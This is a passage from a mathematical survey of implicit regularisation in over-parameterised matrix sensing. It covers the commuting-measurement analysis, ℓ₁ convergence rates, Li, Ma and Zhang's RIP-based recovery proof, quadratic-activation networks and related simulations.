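(log(1/α²) − 1)·trace(Z) + Σ λₖ log λₖ,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of Z. For commuting measurements the flow minimises exactly this function at every α > 0. The coefficient of the trace is 8.2 at α = 0.01 and 17.4 at α = 0.0001. As α shrinks, the trace term dominates and the nuclear norm decides. For very large α the coefficient is negative, so the flow favours a large trace, as it did in the example.

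When several fits share the least trace, the entropy term still matters because it favours more nearly equal eigenvalues. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) proved in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* that, for vectors, the limit is the minimiser with the largest entropy.

Mirror descent with this Φ doesn't need commuting measurements. Wu and Rebeschini proved that, with small enough finite steps, it converges to the minimiser of the same function whenever a PSD fit exists. Mirror descent therefore does what gradient descent was conjectured in 2017 to do, although each step requires a matrix exponential. As the start shrinks, it also recovers X⋆ under the RIP condition of Recht and colleagues.

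They then compared the two algorithms on a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 5, using random Gaussian measurements, which do not commute. With 750 measurements, enough for nuclear norm minimisation to recover the matrix, the two gave closely matching results from every start. With 250 measurements and X₀ smaller than about 10⁻³·I, gradient descent reached a lower effective rank, a smooth count of the significant singular values, but a higher nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues had suspected that a trade-off of this kind explained the gaps in the 2017 plots.

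### Squared parameters and the least ℓ₁ norm

In the shared eigenbasis, the unknown in the commuting problem reduces to a vector x with entries xₖ = uₖ². The data are linear in x, and the trace is the sum of its entries. Since no entry is negative, this sum is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values. Gunasekar and colleagues state as a corollary that gradient flow on the uₖ finds a non-negative fit of least ℓ₁ norm in the limit as the starting point shrinks to zero. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm subject to linear equations is called basis pursuit.

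For commuting measurements, the flow often produces a sparse vector, but not always the sparsest one, because it favors a small norm over a small number of non-zero entries. Take A₁ = diag(1, 0, 0.4) and A₂ = diag(0, 1, 0.4), with both data values equal to 1. The vector (0, 0, 2.5) fits with a single non-zero entry and has sum 2.5. The vector (1, 1, 0) also fits, with two non-zero entries and sum 2, and ν = (1, 1) certifies that no fit has a smaller sum. The flow tends to (1, 1, 0).

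The reduction to vectors also shows that commuting measurements never satisfy RIP at order 2 or above. If v₁ and v₂ are two vectors of the shared basis, the matrix v₁v₂ᵀ + v₂v₁ᵀ has rank two, but every measurement of it is zero. Matrix recovery theorems based on RIP need at least order 2, so no set of measurements satisfies both their assumptions and those of the commuting theorem. The commuting theorem cannot explain the successful reconstructions in the 2017 experiments with random matrices.

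### How fast the gap closes

The vector case is simple enough to yield exact rates. Woodworth and colleagues had bounded the excess norm by a multiple of 1/log(1/α), which shrinks very slowly. Wind and colleagues improved this to a power of α, which they did not identify, and bounded the distance to a minimiser instead of only the excess norm. A vector can have nearly the least norm and still be far from any minimiser.

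Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found it. They used the same model as Woodworth and colleagues, x = u² − v² entry by entry, with every weight starting at α. (Their own α is the square of this one.) Suppose that basis pursuit has a unique solution g, and let S be the set of its non-zero entries. Define

ρ = max over h of (−Σ sign(gᵢ)hᵢ over i in S) / (Σ |hᵢ| over i not in S),

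where h runs over the non-zero vectors that all the measurements send to zero. For 0 < ρ < 1, they proved upper and lower bounds which show that the ℓ₁ distance from the flow's endpoint to g shrinks like α^(2(1−ρ)).

If g + h is another fit with h small, the entries of h outside S add Σ|hᵢ| to the norm, and the entries in S can cancel at most a fraction ρ of that. The norm of g + h therefore exceeds that of g by at least 1 − ρ times the sum of |hᵢ| outside S. If ρ is close to 1, some other fits have almost the same norm as g, and the entropy term can move the endpoint far towards them.

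The proof starts from the same kind of Bregman divergence. Its derivative along every h is zero at its minimiser among the fits. Matt and Stöger split this equation into the entries in S and the unwanted entries outside it. The derivative grows like log(|xᵢ|/α²), so the equation can balance only if this logarithm is at most about ρ times as large for the unwanted entries as for those in S. Exponentiating gives unwanted entries of order (α²)^(1−ρ). Matt and Stöger also constructed problems that attain the constants in their bounds as α goes to zero.

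Their companion note gives analogous bounds for squares alone, the model that corresponds to X = UUᵀ. The two examples above show the difference that ρ makes. With A = diag(2, 1), the fits differ by multiples of (−1, 2), so ρ = 0.5. In the three-entry example they differ by multiples of (−0.4, −0.4, 1), so ρ = 0.8. The closed form gives the size of the entry that should be zero:

| α | A = diag(2, 1), ρ = 0.5 | Three-entry example, ρ = 0.8 |
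|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0040 |

With ρ = 0.99, reducing α from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would shrink the error by only about 9%.

Matt and Stöger saw the effect in simulations with 60 random measurements of a vector with 300 entries, five of them non-zero. Without noise, the error fell quickly as α shrank. With noise, the ℓ₁ minimiser had many more non-zero entries, ρ came close to 1, and the error fell slowly. Networks with three or more layers did better, since their error eventually shrinks in proportion to the starting scale of x, whatever ρ is.

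No single pair of constants works for all problems. Wind and colleagues showed that a bound with universal constants would yield an algorithm that solves basis pursuit to any accuracy on every input, which an earlier theorem rules out. So some problems can need the very small starts that Woodworth and colleagues found necessary, while others converge fast. If general matrices behave similarly, the gaps in the 2017 plots could have closed quickly on some problems and too slowly to notice on others.

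The connection with ℓ₁ minimisation may extend to the whole of training. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) relates this model's training path from a small start to the lasso path, the solutions to ℓ₁-penalised least squares as the penalty weight varies.

### Where the proof stops

Without commutativity the closed form fails at its first step. The derivative of exp(F) equals F′·exp(F) only when F and F′ commute. One can still follow the flow over many short intervals of length ε, treating r as constant in each. The result is X = P·X₀·Pᵀ, where

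P = … exp(−ε𝒜∗(r₃))·exp(−ε𝒜∗(r₂))·exp(−ε𝒜∗(r₁)),

and the limit as ε goes to zero is a time-ordered exponential. The order of the factors now matters, so the integral s no longer determines X.

The 2-by-2 example with data 4 and 2 shows what can go wrong. Its matrices A₁, which measures the upper left entry, and A₂, which measures the off-diagonal entry, have the commutator

A₁A₂ − A₂A₁ = the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0).

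This matrix generates rotations. Suppose U moves a distance ε along A₁, then along A₂, then back along A₁ and back along A₂. The integral s returns to zero, but U has turned by about ε²/2 radians. With ε = 0.1, about 200 such loops turn U by one radian and can move weight into the lower right entry, which neither measurement includes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also cites rotating eigenvectors as a reason why the vector result does not carry over to matrices.

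Further commutators add more directions. In this example, A₁, A₂ and their repeated commutators span all 2-by-2 matrices. Gunasekar and colleagues note that two measurements are generally enough to span all n-by-n matrices in the same way. A suitably erratic r(t) could then steer X towards any PSD matrix. The commuting proof worked for every r(t), but no such proof can exist here, so a general proof has to use the fact that r is the actual residual.

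Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, showed that mirror descent does not solve this problem in general, though their result does not disprove the conjecture. They proved that gradient flow on a reparametrised model is a mirror flow if the parametrisation commutes, which means that following the gradients of any two of its outputs in either order leads to the same point. The map from U to UUᵀ does not commute, and for some starting points and some losses that change over time, no choice of Φ turns the factored flow into a mirror flow. Their proof needs only the upper left entry of UUᵀ and the one beside it, the same two entries measured in the 2-by-2 example.

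Gunasekar and colleagues hoped that the actual residuals would be too smooth to cause much movement through the commutators. A loop with steps of length ε makes progress of order ε², so moving a fixed distance takes about 1/ε² loops, with r changing direction abruptly throughout. For smooth residuals, they expected the commutator terms to become negligible next to 𝒜∗(s) as the start shrinks. Their numerical checks were consistent with this, both for the residuals of the actual flow and for other, random choices of r(t).

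But smoothness may not be enough, because a smaller start also makes training longer. In the earlier diagonal example with targets 4 and 1, the flow takes time proportional to log(1/α) to learn the larger entry, then another such period, with a different residual, to learn the smaller one. Suppose a problem has two such periods and the matrices 𝒜∗(r) for their residuals do not commute. The first commutator term is proportional to the product of the two durations, so it grows like log²(1/α), while 𝒜∗(s) grows only like log(1/α).

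## The first recovery proof under the restricted isometry property

When the measurements do not commute, the path has no closed form, so a proof has to follow the iterates step by step. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) did this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, which they posted seven months after the conjecture and revised until 2019. They assumed more than the conjecture does, namely that the measurements satisfy RIP and that the data come from an unknown low-rank matrix X⋆. Under these assumptions, they proved that gradient descent on a full-size factor, with a finite step size, comes close to X⋆ itself after a stated number of steps.

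### The theorem

Scale the problem so that the largest eigenvalue of X⋆ is 1. Let r⋆ be the rank of X⋆, and let κ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The factor U is n-by-n and starts at U₀ = αB, where B is any orthonormal matrix, such as the identity. Gradient descent with step size η is

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ − ηMₜUₜ, with Mₜ = 𝒜∗(𝒜(UₜUₜᵀ − X⋆)).

This Mₜ is the matrix 𝒜∗(r) of the earlier sections, since y = 𝒜(X⋆). The theorem has three conditions, in which c is a small absolute constant:

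- 𝒜 satisfies RIP at order 4r⋆ with δ ≤ c/(κ³·√r⋆·log² n).
- The start has α ≤ c/n.
- The step size has η ≤ cδ.

Then, up to constant factors, every iteration T between κ·log(n/α)/η and 1/(η·√(nκα)) satisfies

‖U_T U_Tᵀ − X⋆‖_F² ≤ C·α√n/κ².

Suppose n = 100, κ = 1 and the hidden constants are 1. With α = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee holds from iteration 18/η to iteration 100/η, and the squared error is at most 10⁻⁵. With α = 10⁻⁸, it holds from 23/η to 1,000/η, and the bound falls to 10⁻⁷. A smaller start therefore gives a smaller error bound and a longer window, though the window begins slightly later.

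The conjecture assumes infinitesimal steps, but this proof only requires the step size η to be below a multiple of δ. For bounded κ, gradient descent with a step of that size reaches the window after about √r⋆ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Gaussian measurements satisfy the RIP condition once m is of order nr⋆²·κ⁶·log⁴ n, or roughly nr⋆² for well-conditioned matrices.

Li, Ma and Zhang prove in detail a version with log²(n/α) instead of log² n in the condition on δ. The two agree when α is a fixed power of 1/n. But under the log²(n/α) condition, a given δ does not cover arbitrarily small α, as Stöger and Soltanolkotabi later pointed out.

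*On the Computational and Statistical Complexity of Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing* lists further restrictions: the data contain no noise, U must be full-size, and the guarantee holds only inside the window. It also reports that when the data are noisy, giving U too many columns makes the statistical error larger than with a factor of the correct rank and slows convergence from linear to sublinear.

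### Where the measured gradient can be trusted

Suppose first that there are infinitely many Gaussian measurements, scaled so that 𝒜∗𝒜 is the identity. Then Mₜ = UₜUₜᵀ − X⋆ and the update becomes

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ(I − ηUₜᵀUₜ) + ηX⋆Uₜ.

The first term shrinks every singular value of U, and the second pushes U only within the column space of X⋆. Neither term makes the part of U outside that space grow, so the iterates stay close to rank r⋆ even though U has n columns.

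With few measurements, the loss cannot resemble this ideal loss everywhere. There are exact fits far from X⋆, where the measured loss is zero and the ideal one is large. On low-rank matrices, though, RIP makes the two gradients close. Let Y and Z have low rank and Frobenius norm 1. Then

4⟨𝒜(Y), 𝒜(Z)⟩ = ‖𝒜(Y + Z)‖² − ‖𝒜(Y − Z)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Y + Z‖_F² − (1 − δ)‖Y − Z‖_F² = 4⟨Y, Z⟩ + 4δ,

and the same calculation gives a matching lower bound. So 𝒜 preserves inner products between low-rank matrices up to δ. Now put Z = vvᵀ for a unit vector v. The result says that |vᵀ(𝒜∗𝒜(Y) − Y)v| is at most δ‖Y‖_F for every v, so no eigenvalue of 𝒜∗𝒜(Y) − Y exceeds δ‖Y‖_F in size.

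This explains much of the condition on δ. If Y = UUᵀ − X⋆ has bounded eigenvalues and rank of order r⋆, its Frobenius norm is at most of order √r⋆, and the gradient is off by about δ√r⋆. In the weakest direction of X⋆, the signal that makes U grow has strength only 1/κ. Unless δ√r⋆ is well below 1/κ, the gradient error can overwhelm that signal.

The iterates are never exactly low-rank, because U starts at full rank. Splitting a high-rank matrix Y into rank-one pieces and adding up their errors gives the weaker bound δ‖Y‖∗. Suppose the unwanted part E of U has 100 singular values of 0.001 each. Then EEᵀ has nuclear norm 0.0001, and its effect on the gradient is negligible. If each singular value were 0.1, the nuclear norm would be 1, as large as that of a rank-one X⋆.

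The gradient is reliable while E is small, but its remaining inaccuracy can make E grow slightly at every step. The proof therefore has to show that U reaches X⋆ before E grows too large, which requires estimating the speed of U as well as its direction.

### The proof for rank one

Li, Ma and Zhang first treat X⋆ = u⋆u⋆ᵀ, where u⋆ is a unit vector, under RIP at order 4 with δ at most a small constant such as 0.01. They split the factor into a part along u⋆ and an error:

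Uₜ = u⋆wₜᵀ + Eₜ, where wₜ = Uₜᵀu⋆.

The columns of the error Eₜ are orthogonal to u⋆. The length ‖wₜ‖ measures the signal, and recovery means ‖wₜ‖ = 1 and Eₜ = 0. At the start, ‖wₜ‖ and ‖Eₜ‖, the largest singular value of Eₜ, both equal α.

Under the ideal update the two parts obey

wₜ₊₁ = (1 + η(1 − ‖wₜ‖²))wₜ − ηEₜᵀEₜwₜ,

Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ(I − ηUₜᵀUₜ).

The signal grows by a factor of nearly 1 + η per step while it is small, then levels off at length 1, and the error never grows.

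To pass to the real update, write UUᵀ − X⋆ as EEᵀ plus the matrix

(‖w‖² − 1)u⋆u⋆ᵀ + u⋆(Ew)ᵀ + (Ew)u⋆ᵀ,

which has rank at most 2. The Frobenius bound applies to this matrix and the nuclear norm bound to EEᵀ. As long as ‖E‖_F ≤ ½ and ‖w‖² ≤ 3/2, the real gradient step differs from the ideal one by at most 2ηδ(‖w‖ + ‖E‖). Hence

‖Eₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 + 2ηδ)‖Eₜ‖ + 2ηδ‖wₜ‖,

‖wₜ₊₁‖ ≥ (1 + η(1 − ‖wₜ‖² − ‖Eₜ‖² − 2δ))‖wₜ‖ − 2ηδ‖Eₜ‖.

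The rest of the argument has two stages.

**While the signal is below ½**, the quantity 1 − ‖wₜ‖² is at least ¾ and the other terms are small, so the signal grows by at least a factor of 1 + η/3 per step. This bound is conservative, since with δ = 0.01 the inequality gives about 1 + 0.7η. Each step multiplies the existing error by only 1 + 2ηδ, but also adds at most 2ηδ‖wₜ‖ from the signal. Summing these contributions as a geometric series shows that their total never exceeds 6δ/(1 − 6δ) times the current signal.

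With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the error's own growth factor is 1 + 0.02η. If the signal grows only at the guaranteed rate, the bounds are:

| Steps | Signal | Error left over from the start | Error received from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 6/η | 0.0074 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |
| 12/η | 0.055 | 0.0013 | 0.0034 |
| 18.6/η | 0.49 | 0.0015 | 0.031 |

The signal has grown almost 500-fold, while the error left over from the start has grown by less than half. The last column stays at about 6% of the signal. In general, the total error in this stage is at most 9δ.

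Once the signal reaches length ½, it needs a further log(1/δ)/η steps, up to a constant, to come within order δ of length 1. Under the ideal update, its length grows from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 2.5/η steps. Each step adds roughly 2ηδ to the error, so in the example this stage adds about 0.05. In general, the error ends at order δ·log(1/δ).

One more estimate is necessary, because the error has many singular values and the bounds above control only the largest. The square of ‖Eₜ‖_F starts at about α²n and increases per step by at most

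2ηδ‖Eₜwₜ‖ + 1.5ηδ‖Eₜ‖² + 9η².

The last term comes from the finite step length. The proof requires η to be at most of order δ²/log(1/(δα)) so that the total of this term stays below the other terms. In the example, this bound is about 9·10⁻⁶ times a small constant, so the first stage alone could take more than two million steps. Li, Ma and Zhang used η = 0.0025 in their simulations.

The final error follows from the identity

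‖UUᵀ − X⋆‖_F² = (1 − ‖w‖²)² + 2‖Ew‖² + ‖EEᵀ‖_F²,

which gives a Frobenius error of order δ·log(1/δ). Unlike the bound in the main theorem, this one does not improve as α shrinks. The table explains why: most of the final error came from the signal and not from the start. It is also an error of a special kind. The signal passes on multiples of wₜᵀ, so U is close to (u⋆ + q)wᵀ for some small vector q. The iterate still has nearly rank one, but its direction has tilted away from u⋆ by an angle of order δ, and the fixed split counts the tilt as error.

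### A subspace that moves with the iterates

The tilt is a more serious problem for higher ranks, because gradient descent fits the eigenvalues of X⋆ at different times. Let X⋆ have eigenvalues 1 and ¼, with δ = 0.01 and α = 0.001 as before. Under the ideal update, the signal in the stronger direction reaches ½ after about 6.4/η steps. By then the weaker signal has grown from 0.001 to only 0.005. A tilt of order 0.01 in the stronger direction can therefore be larger than the weaker signal, and a proof that counts the tilt as error could no longer show that the signal outgrows the error.

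Li, Ma and Zhang therefore let the signal subspace move. Let S₀ be the column space of X⋆, and after each step set

Sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηMₜ)Sₜ.

The signal Zₜ is now the projection of Uₜ onto Sₜ, and Eₜ is the rest. A gradient step multiplies Uₜ by the same matrix I − ηMₜ, so it carries Zₜ entirely into Sₜ₊₁. The error then obeys

Eₜ₊₁ = (I − Pₜ₊₁)(I − ηMₜ)Eₜ,

where Pₜ₊₁ is the projection onto Sₜ₊₁. The signal no longer appears on the right except through Mₜ, so it can change how fast the error multiplies but cannot add to it. Let θₜ be the largest angle between Sₜ and the column space of X⋆. Then ‖Eₜ‖ grows per step by a factor of at most 1 + η·O(δ√r⋆ + sin θₜ).

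The price is that Sₜ might drift away from the space it is supposed to approximate. The proof controls the drift, the error and the signal together, by induction over the steps:

- The bound on sin θₜ grows at most linearly with the number of steps, and it stays small up to the end of the run.
- The error, which starts at size α, never exceeds 4α.
- The weakest singular value of the signal grows by at least a factor of 1 + η/(8κ) per step until it reaches 1/(2√κ), half of its final value.

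The weakest signal takes about κ·log(n/α)/η steps to grow. The squared logarithm in the condition on δ also comes from this step count. The angle accumulates over these steps, and the error grows over the same steps at a rate that depends on the angle. The exponent in the bound on Eₜ is therefore quadratic in the number of steps, so δ has to shrink like the inverse square of the logarithm to keep the exponent bounded.

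Meanwhile, the signal Zₜ₊₁ equals a gradient step from Zₜ, up to corrections proportional to ‖Eₜ‖. Once the weakest singular value has reached 1/(2√κ), the loss satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning that the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. From then on, the squared distance to X⋆ shrinks by a factor of 1 − η/(8κ) per step, apart from an additive term of order η·√(nr⋆)·‖Eₜ‖. Since ‖Eₜ‖ is still at most a multiple of α, starting with a smaller α improves the final accuracy.

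The guarantee covers only a limited number of iterations because the proof does not show that Eₜ shrinks. Near X⋆, Eₜ grows more slowly because its growth rate there is proportional to the small remaining distance between UUᵀ and X⋆ plus a multiple of ‖Eₜ‖. The bound on Eₜ therefore holds for many iterations but not indefinitely, and the theorem does not cover later iterations.

### Networks with quadratic activations

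The same mathematics describes a small nonlinear network. Let the network have one hidden layer, in which each unit takes the inner product of the input x with a weight vector uⱼ and squares it, and let the output be the sum of the units. With the weight vectors as the columns of U, the output is

Σⱼ (uⱼᵀx)² = xᵀUUᵀx = trace(xxᵀ·UUᵀ).

Each training example is a measurement of UUᵀ with the rank-one matrix A = xxᵀ. If a "teacher" network with r⋆ hidden units produced the labels, learning the teacher with a network of n hidden units is matrix sensing with a full-size factor. The individual weight vectors, which are the columns of U, cannot be recovered, because multiplying U on the right by a rotation matrix changes them but leaves UUᵀ the same.

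The theorem does not apply directly, because Gaussian inputs x give measurements that violate RIP. Consider the rank-one matrix x₁x₁ᵀ/‖x₁‖², which has Frobenius norm 1. Its first measurement is ‖x₁‖², or about n. The average of the m squared measurements is therefore at least about n²/m, which is far above any constant when m is much smaller than n².

Li, Ma and Zhang remove such outliers by truncation. The loss skips every example for which the network's current output exceeds a threshold that is logarithmic in the dimension. They proved that for truncated measurements, with high probability and for every symmetric X at once,

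𝒜∗𝒜(X) ≈ 2X + trace(X)·I,

with an error of at most δ‖X‖∗ once m is of order n/δ², up to logarithms. The nuclear norm of a matrix with bounded eigenvalues and rank r⋆ can be as large as r⋆, so this δ must be smaller than the one for matrix sensing by a factor of r⋆.

The factor 2 only rescales the step, but the multiple of the identity is a real difference. It adds c·I to Mₜ, where c = ‖Uₜ‖_F² − trace(X⋆), and so scales the whole matrix U up or down at every step. The algorithm undoes this by dividing by 1 − ηc after each gradient step:

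(I − ηM′ − ηcI)U/(1 − ηc) = (I − (η/(1 − ηc))·M′)U,

where M′ is Mₜ without the identity term. The right-hand side is an ordinary matrix sensing step with a slightly different step size, and the earlier proof carries over. The algorithm has to know trace(X⋆), which one can estimate by averaging the labels. Li, Ma and Zhang compare the rescaling to weight decay. They left plain gradient descent on the network to future work, so their theorem covers a modified algorithm.

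Later work on these networks has mostly used other tools. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) subtract the mean from each squared activation, which replaces xxᵀ by a multiple of xxᵀ − I and removes the identity term without rescaling. They let both network widths grow in proportion to n and the number of examples in proportion to n². They use methods from statistical physics, partly without rigorous proof, to derive the exact number of examples at which gradient flow recovers the teacher as a penalty on the squared weights tends to zero. For training without a penalty, they conjecture a threshold and support it numerically.

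A penalty on the squared weights is a nuclear norm penalty on UUᵀ, and *The Nuclear Route* (2025) uses this equivalence to map over-parameterised quadratic networks to nuclear-norm-regularised matrix recovery. In both papers, an explicit penalty provides much of the regularisation that Li, Ma and Zhang attributed to the algorithm.

Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis (2020) showed in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* that with enough rank-one measurements of an exactly low-rank X⋆, no other PSD matrix fits the data. In this setting, any algorithm that finds a PSD matrix fitting the data therefore recovers X⋆.

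An argument by Geyer and colleagues for positive definite measurement matrices helps explain this. It assumes that some combination B = ΣφᵢAᵢ is positive definite. For the network, the average of the xᵢxᵢᵀ is such a combination once there are at least n examples. Every fit X then has trace(BX) = Σφᵢyᵢ. With B factored as VVᵀ, the change of variables Y = VᵀXV gives all PSD fits the same trace, and hence the same nuclear norm. If nuclear norm minimisation has a unique solution in the new variables, there can be only one PSD fit.

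Success on a quadratic network is therefore weaker evidence of implicit regularisation than success with Gaussian measurement matrices, unless one also shows that some PSD matrices fit the measurements but are far from the true matrix.

### The simulations

Li, Ma and Zhang tested their claims on random problems. They drew the entries of a factor U⋆ from a Gaussian distribution, scaled its columns to length 1 and set X⋆ = U⋆U⋆ᵀ, so that the largest eigenvalue was close to 1. The entries of the measurement matrices were also Gaussian. They measured test error as the Frobenius distance to X⋆ divided by the norm of X⋆. They repeated each experiment three times with new measurements.

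In the first experiments, X⋆ had rank 5, there were 5nr⋆ measurements, and U started at αI. After 10,000 iterations, the gap between training and test error was smaller for smaller α. In a longer comparison of α = 1 with α = 0.001, the run from α = 1 reached a training error below 10⁻⁴, but its test error stayed around 0.1. Other PSD matrices therefore fitted these data almost perfectly, and the small start kept gradient descent away from them.

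In another run, which started at 0.01·I, the test error kept falling throughout 100,000 iterations. For n = 100, the size reported for the paper's last experiment, the theorem's guarantee with this α and a step size of 0.0025 would end after a few hundred iterations if its constants were near 1. At least on this problem, the upper limit on iterations seems to come from the method of proof, not from gradient descent starting to overfit.

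The experiment on quadratic networks used a large starting point, the identity, with n = 100, rank 5 and 2,500 examples. Stochastic gradient descent, using one random example per step, reduced the training error to 10⁻⁷, but the test error remained large. Full gradient descent gave the same result. If X⋆ had been the only PSD matrix that came close to fitting the examples, as in the uniqueness results above, such a small training error would have guaranteed a small test error. With 2,500 examples, the PSD constraint was evidently not enough to single out X⋆, and the size of the starting point still mattered.

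The remaining experiment compared the factored method with projected gradient descent on X, which the 2017 experiments had also used for comparison. X⋆ had rank one, and the number of measurements ranged from 5n to 35n. Both methods used the same step size and stopped when the training error fell below 0.001 or after 10,000 iterations. The factored method recovered X⋆ accurately throughout. Projected gradient descent was much less accurate, and its results got worse when n rose from 100 to 150.

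A result in *Regularization-free estimation in trace regression with symmetric positive semidefinite matrices* (Slawski, Li and Hein, 2015) helps to explain both observations. It concerns symmetric Gaussian measurement matrices with the same distribution as Li, Ma and Zhang's after symmetrisation. If m is below n(n+1)/4 by any fixed fraction, with high probability some non-zero PSD matrix Δ satisfies 𝒜(Δ) = 0. Adding any positive multiple of Δ to X⋆ gives another PSD matrix that fits the data, so the data and the PSD constraint together do not bound the error, even when X⋆ has rank one.

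For n = 100, the threshold of Slawski and colleagues is 2,525 measurements, or about 25n, which is within the experiment's range. For n = 150, it is about 5,660, or nearly 38n, which exceeds the largest number tested, 5,250. The threshold grows like n², but the experiment increased m only in proportion to n, so for n = 150 bad PSD fits were available to projected descent at every sample size tested. The same fits were available to the factored method, but it did not converge to them.

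## How much of the conjecture a restricted isometry proof settles

Li, Ma and Zhang wrote in their abstract that their results "solve the conjecture" under RIP, and later authors repeated the claim. Wu and Rebeschini, for example, cite the theorem as a proof that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm when the measurements satisfy RIP. But the theorem is about how far the iterates are from a low-rank matrix that produced the data, over a limited range of iterations, whereas the conjecture is about which fit gradient flow selects at the end of training, for any linear measurements and any data.

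### Lowest rank and least nuclear norm coincide

Under the theorem's RIP condition, X⋆ is the only fit of lowest rank and, by a result of Cai and Zhang, also the only fit of least nuclear norm. Reaching X⋆ therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent favors low rank or low nuclear norm. Li, Ma and Zhang note this coincidence, writing that the algorithm picks up "the minimum rank or trace norm solution".

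Minimising other quantities can give the same solution. In the 2-by-2 example with data 4 and 2, X⋆ has the smallest determinant and Frobenius norm of all the PSD fits, as well as the smallest nuclear norm, so an algorithm that minimised any of the three over those fits would recover X⋆.

Under RIP, even a weak bias toward low rank is enough to recover X⋆. Suppose Z fits the data and has rank at most 3r⋆. Then Z − X⋆ has rank at most 4r⋆ and all its measurements are zero, so RIP at order 4r⋆ implies Z = X⋆. For example, if X⋆ has rank 5, every other matrix that fits the data has rank at least 16.

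Eftekhari and Zygalakis (2020), in *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing*, used the same idea in a recovery theorem that does not involve the nuclear norm. They start the flow at a factor U₀ whose rank is at least r⋆ but well below n. The flow cannot raise the rank, so if it ends at a fit, RIP at order 2·rank(U₀) implies that the fit is X⋆. The start need not be close to zero. To prove that the flow reaches a fit, they assume that the initial training error is below a threshold that is hard to compute in practice.

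They also ran simulations with n = 30, a true rank of 2 and 240 Gaussian measurements. When the start had Frobenius norm 1, gradient descent came much closer to X⋆ from a low-rank U₀ than from a high-rank one. When the norm was 10⁻³, the rank of U₀ made little difference.

The proof by Li, Ma and Zhang also relies on rank. In the commuting case, the path stays in a set that depends on the measurement matrices but not on the data. This dependence is reversed in their proof, which shows that under RIP the iterates stay close to matrices whose rank is no higher than the data require. The proof never compares the iterate's nuclear norm with that of another fit, so it is better evidence for a bias toward low rank than for the conjectured bias toward minimum nuclear norm.

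Whether the lowest-rank fit and the least nuclear norm fit coincide also depends on the data. If a full-rank matrix produced the data, the two fits can differ even when the measurements satisfy RIP at low orders. The conjecture covers such data, but the theorem does not. Testing whether gradient descent tends toward low rank or low nuclear norm requires problems outside the theorem, such as Wu and Rebeschini's runs with too few measurements, which suggested low rank.

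### Training to the end before shrinking the start

The conjecture takes α to zero only after gradient descent has converged, whereas the theorem fixes α and covers a window of iterations. Eftekhari and Zygalakis point out that the theorem does not guarantee convergence to X⋆. After the window, the unwanted part of U might build up and push the iterates away from X⋆, although they never saw this happen numerically.

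The window is long enough to make some kinds of later departure unlikely. A component that grows exponentially from size α becomes large after a time of order log(1/α). The window ends at a time of order 1/√α, which exceeds any fixed multiple of log(1/α) when α is small enough. A departure that came after the window for every small α would therefore have to be a slower drift.

But the theorem does not allow α to go to zero with the measurements fixed, because δ must shrink like 1/log²(n/α) in the version that Li, Ma and Zhang prove in detail. The required number of Gaussian measurements therefore grows like log⁴(n/α). With n = 100, this number is about 8 times as large at α = 10⁻⁸ as at α = 10⁻⁴, and 81 times as large at α = 10⁻¹⁶. Well before α reached zero, the theorem would require enough measurements to determine X⋆ by solving linear equations.

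Stöger and Soltanolkotabi removed this obstacle by proving a result whose condition on δ does not involve α, for the same kind of start, α times an orthonormal matrix. Their bound on the Frobenius error is proportional to α^(21/16), so making α 100 times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of about 420, compared with 10 in the earlier theorem. However, the bound holds only at a single iteration, and they left the analysis of later iterations to future work.

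Their simulations, which ran for 400,000 iterations, show what can happen later. They used n = 200, a true rank of 5, 10,000 Gaussian measurements and a factor with 180 columns. With α = 10⁻³, the training and test errors fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The training error went towards zero but the test error did not, which suggests that at a fixed α gradient descent ends at a fit close to X⋆ but not at X⋆.

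Part of the slowness occurs even when 𝒜 measures every entry. In that case, a diagonal entry x with target zero follows dx/dt = −2x², so x = x₀/(1 + 2x₀t) and x² falls only like 1/t². *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023) proves a lower bound of the same order for factors with more columns than the true rank.

Two results address the end of training. Eftekhari and Zygalakis show that, under a further condition on the measurements, the flow converges to X⋆ if U has rank at most 2r⋆ at some late time. From a full-rank start, U never meets this rank condition exactly, because the flow only multiplies U by invertible matrices.

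Li, Luo and Lyu proved a theorem that takes the limits in the same order as the conjecture. It requires the largest eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(y) to be positive and have multiplicity one, and the loss to be analytic, as every polynomial is. They consider the path that leaves zero along the corresponding eigenvector. If this path stays bounded and ends at a minimiser of the loss over all PSD matrices, then, as α goes to zero, the endpoint of the full-size flow tends to that minimiser. The theorem does not need RIP, but it covers only problems with a rank-one solution because the minimiser has rank one.

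Analyticity and the theorem of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi together close the gap for higher ranks too. The measurements are fixed here, and f denotes the loss.

1. For every small α, gradient descent comes within a multiple of α^(21/16) of X⋆. The bound holds for arbitrarily small steps, so it carries over to the flow. The loss at that moment tends to zero with α.
2. Because f is a polynomial, the Łojasiewicz inequality applies. Near the factors with UUᵀ = X⋆, it gives ‖∇f‖ ≥ C·f^θ for some C > 0 and some θ < 1.
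3. Along the flow, f falls at the rate ‖∇f‖², while U moves at speed ‖∇f‖. The quantity f^(1−θ) therefore falls by at least (1 − θ)C for each unit of distance that U travels. The remaining distance is at most f^(1−θ)/((1 − θ)C).
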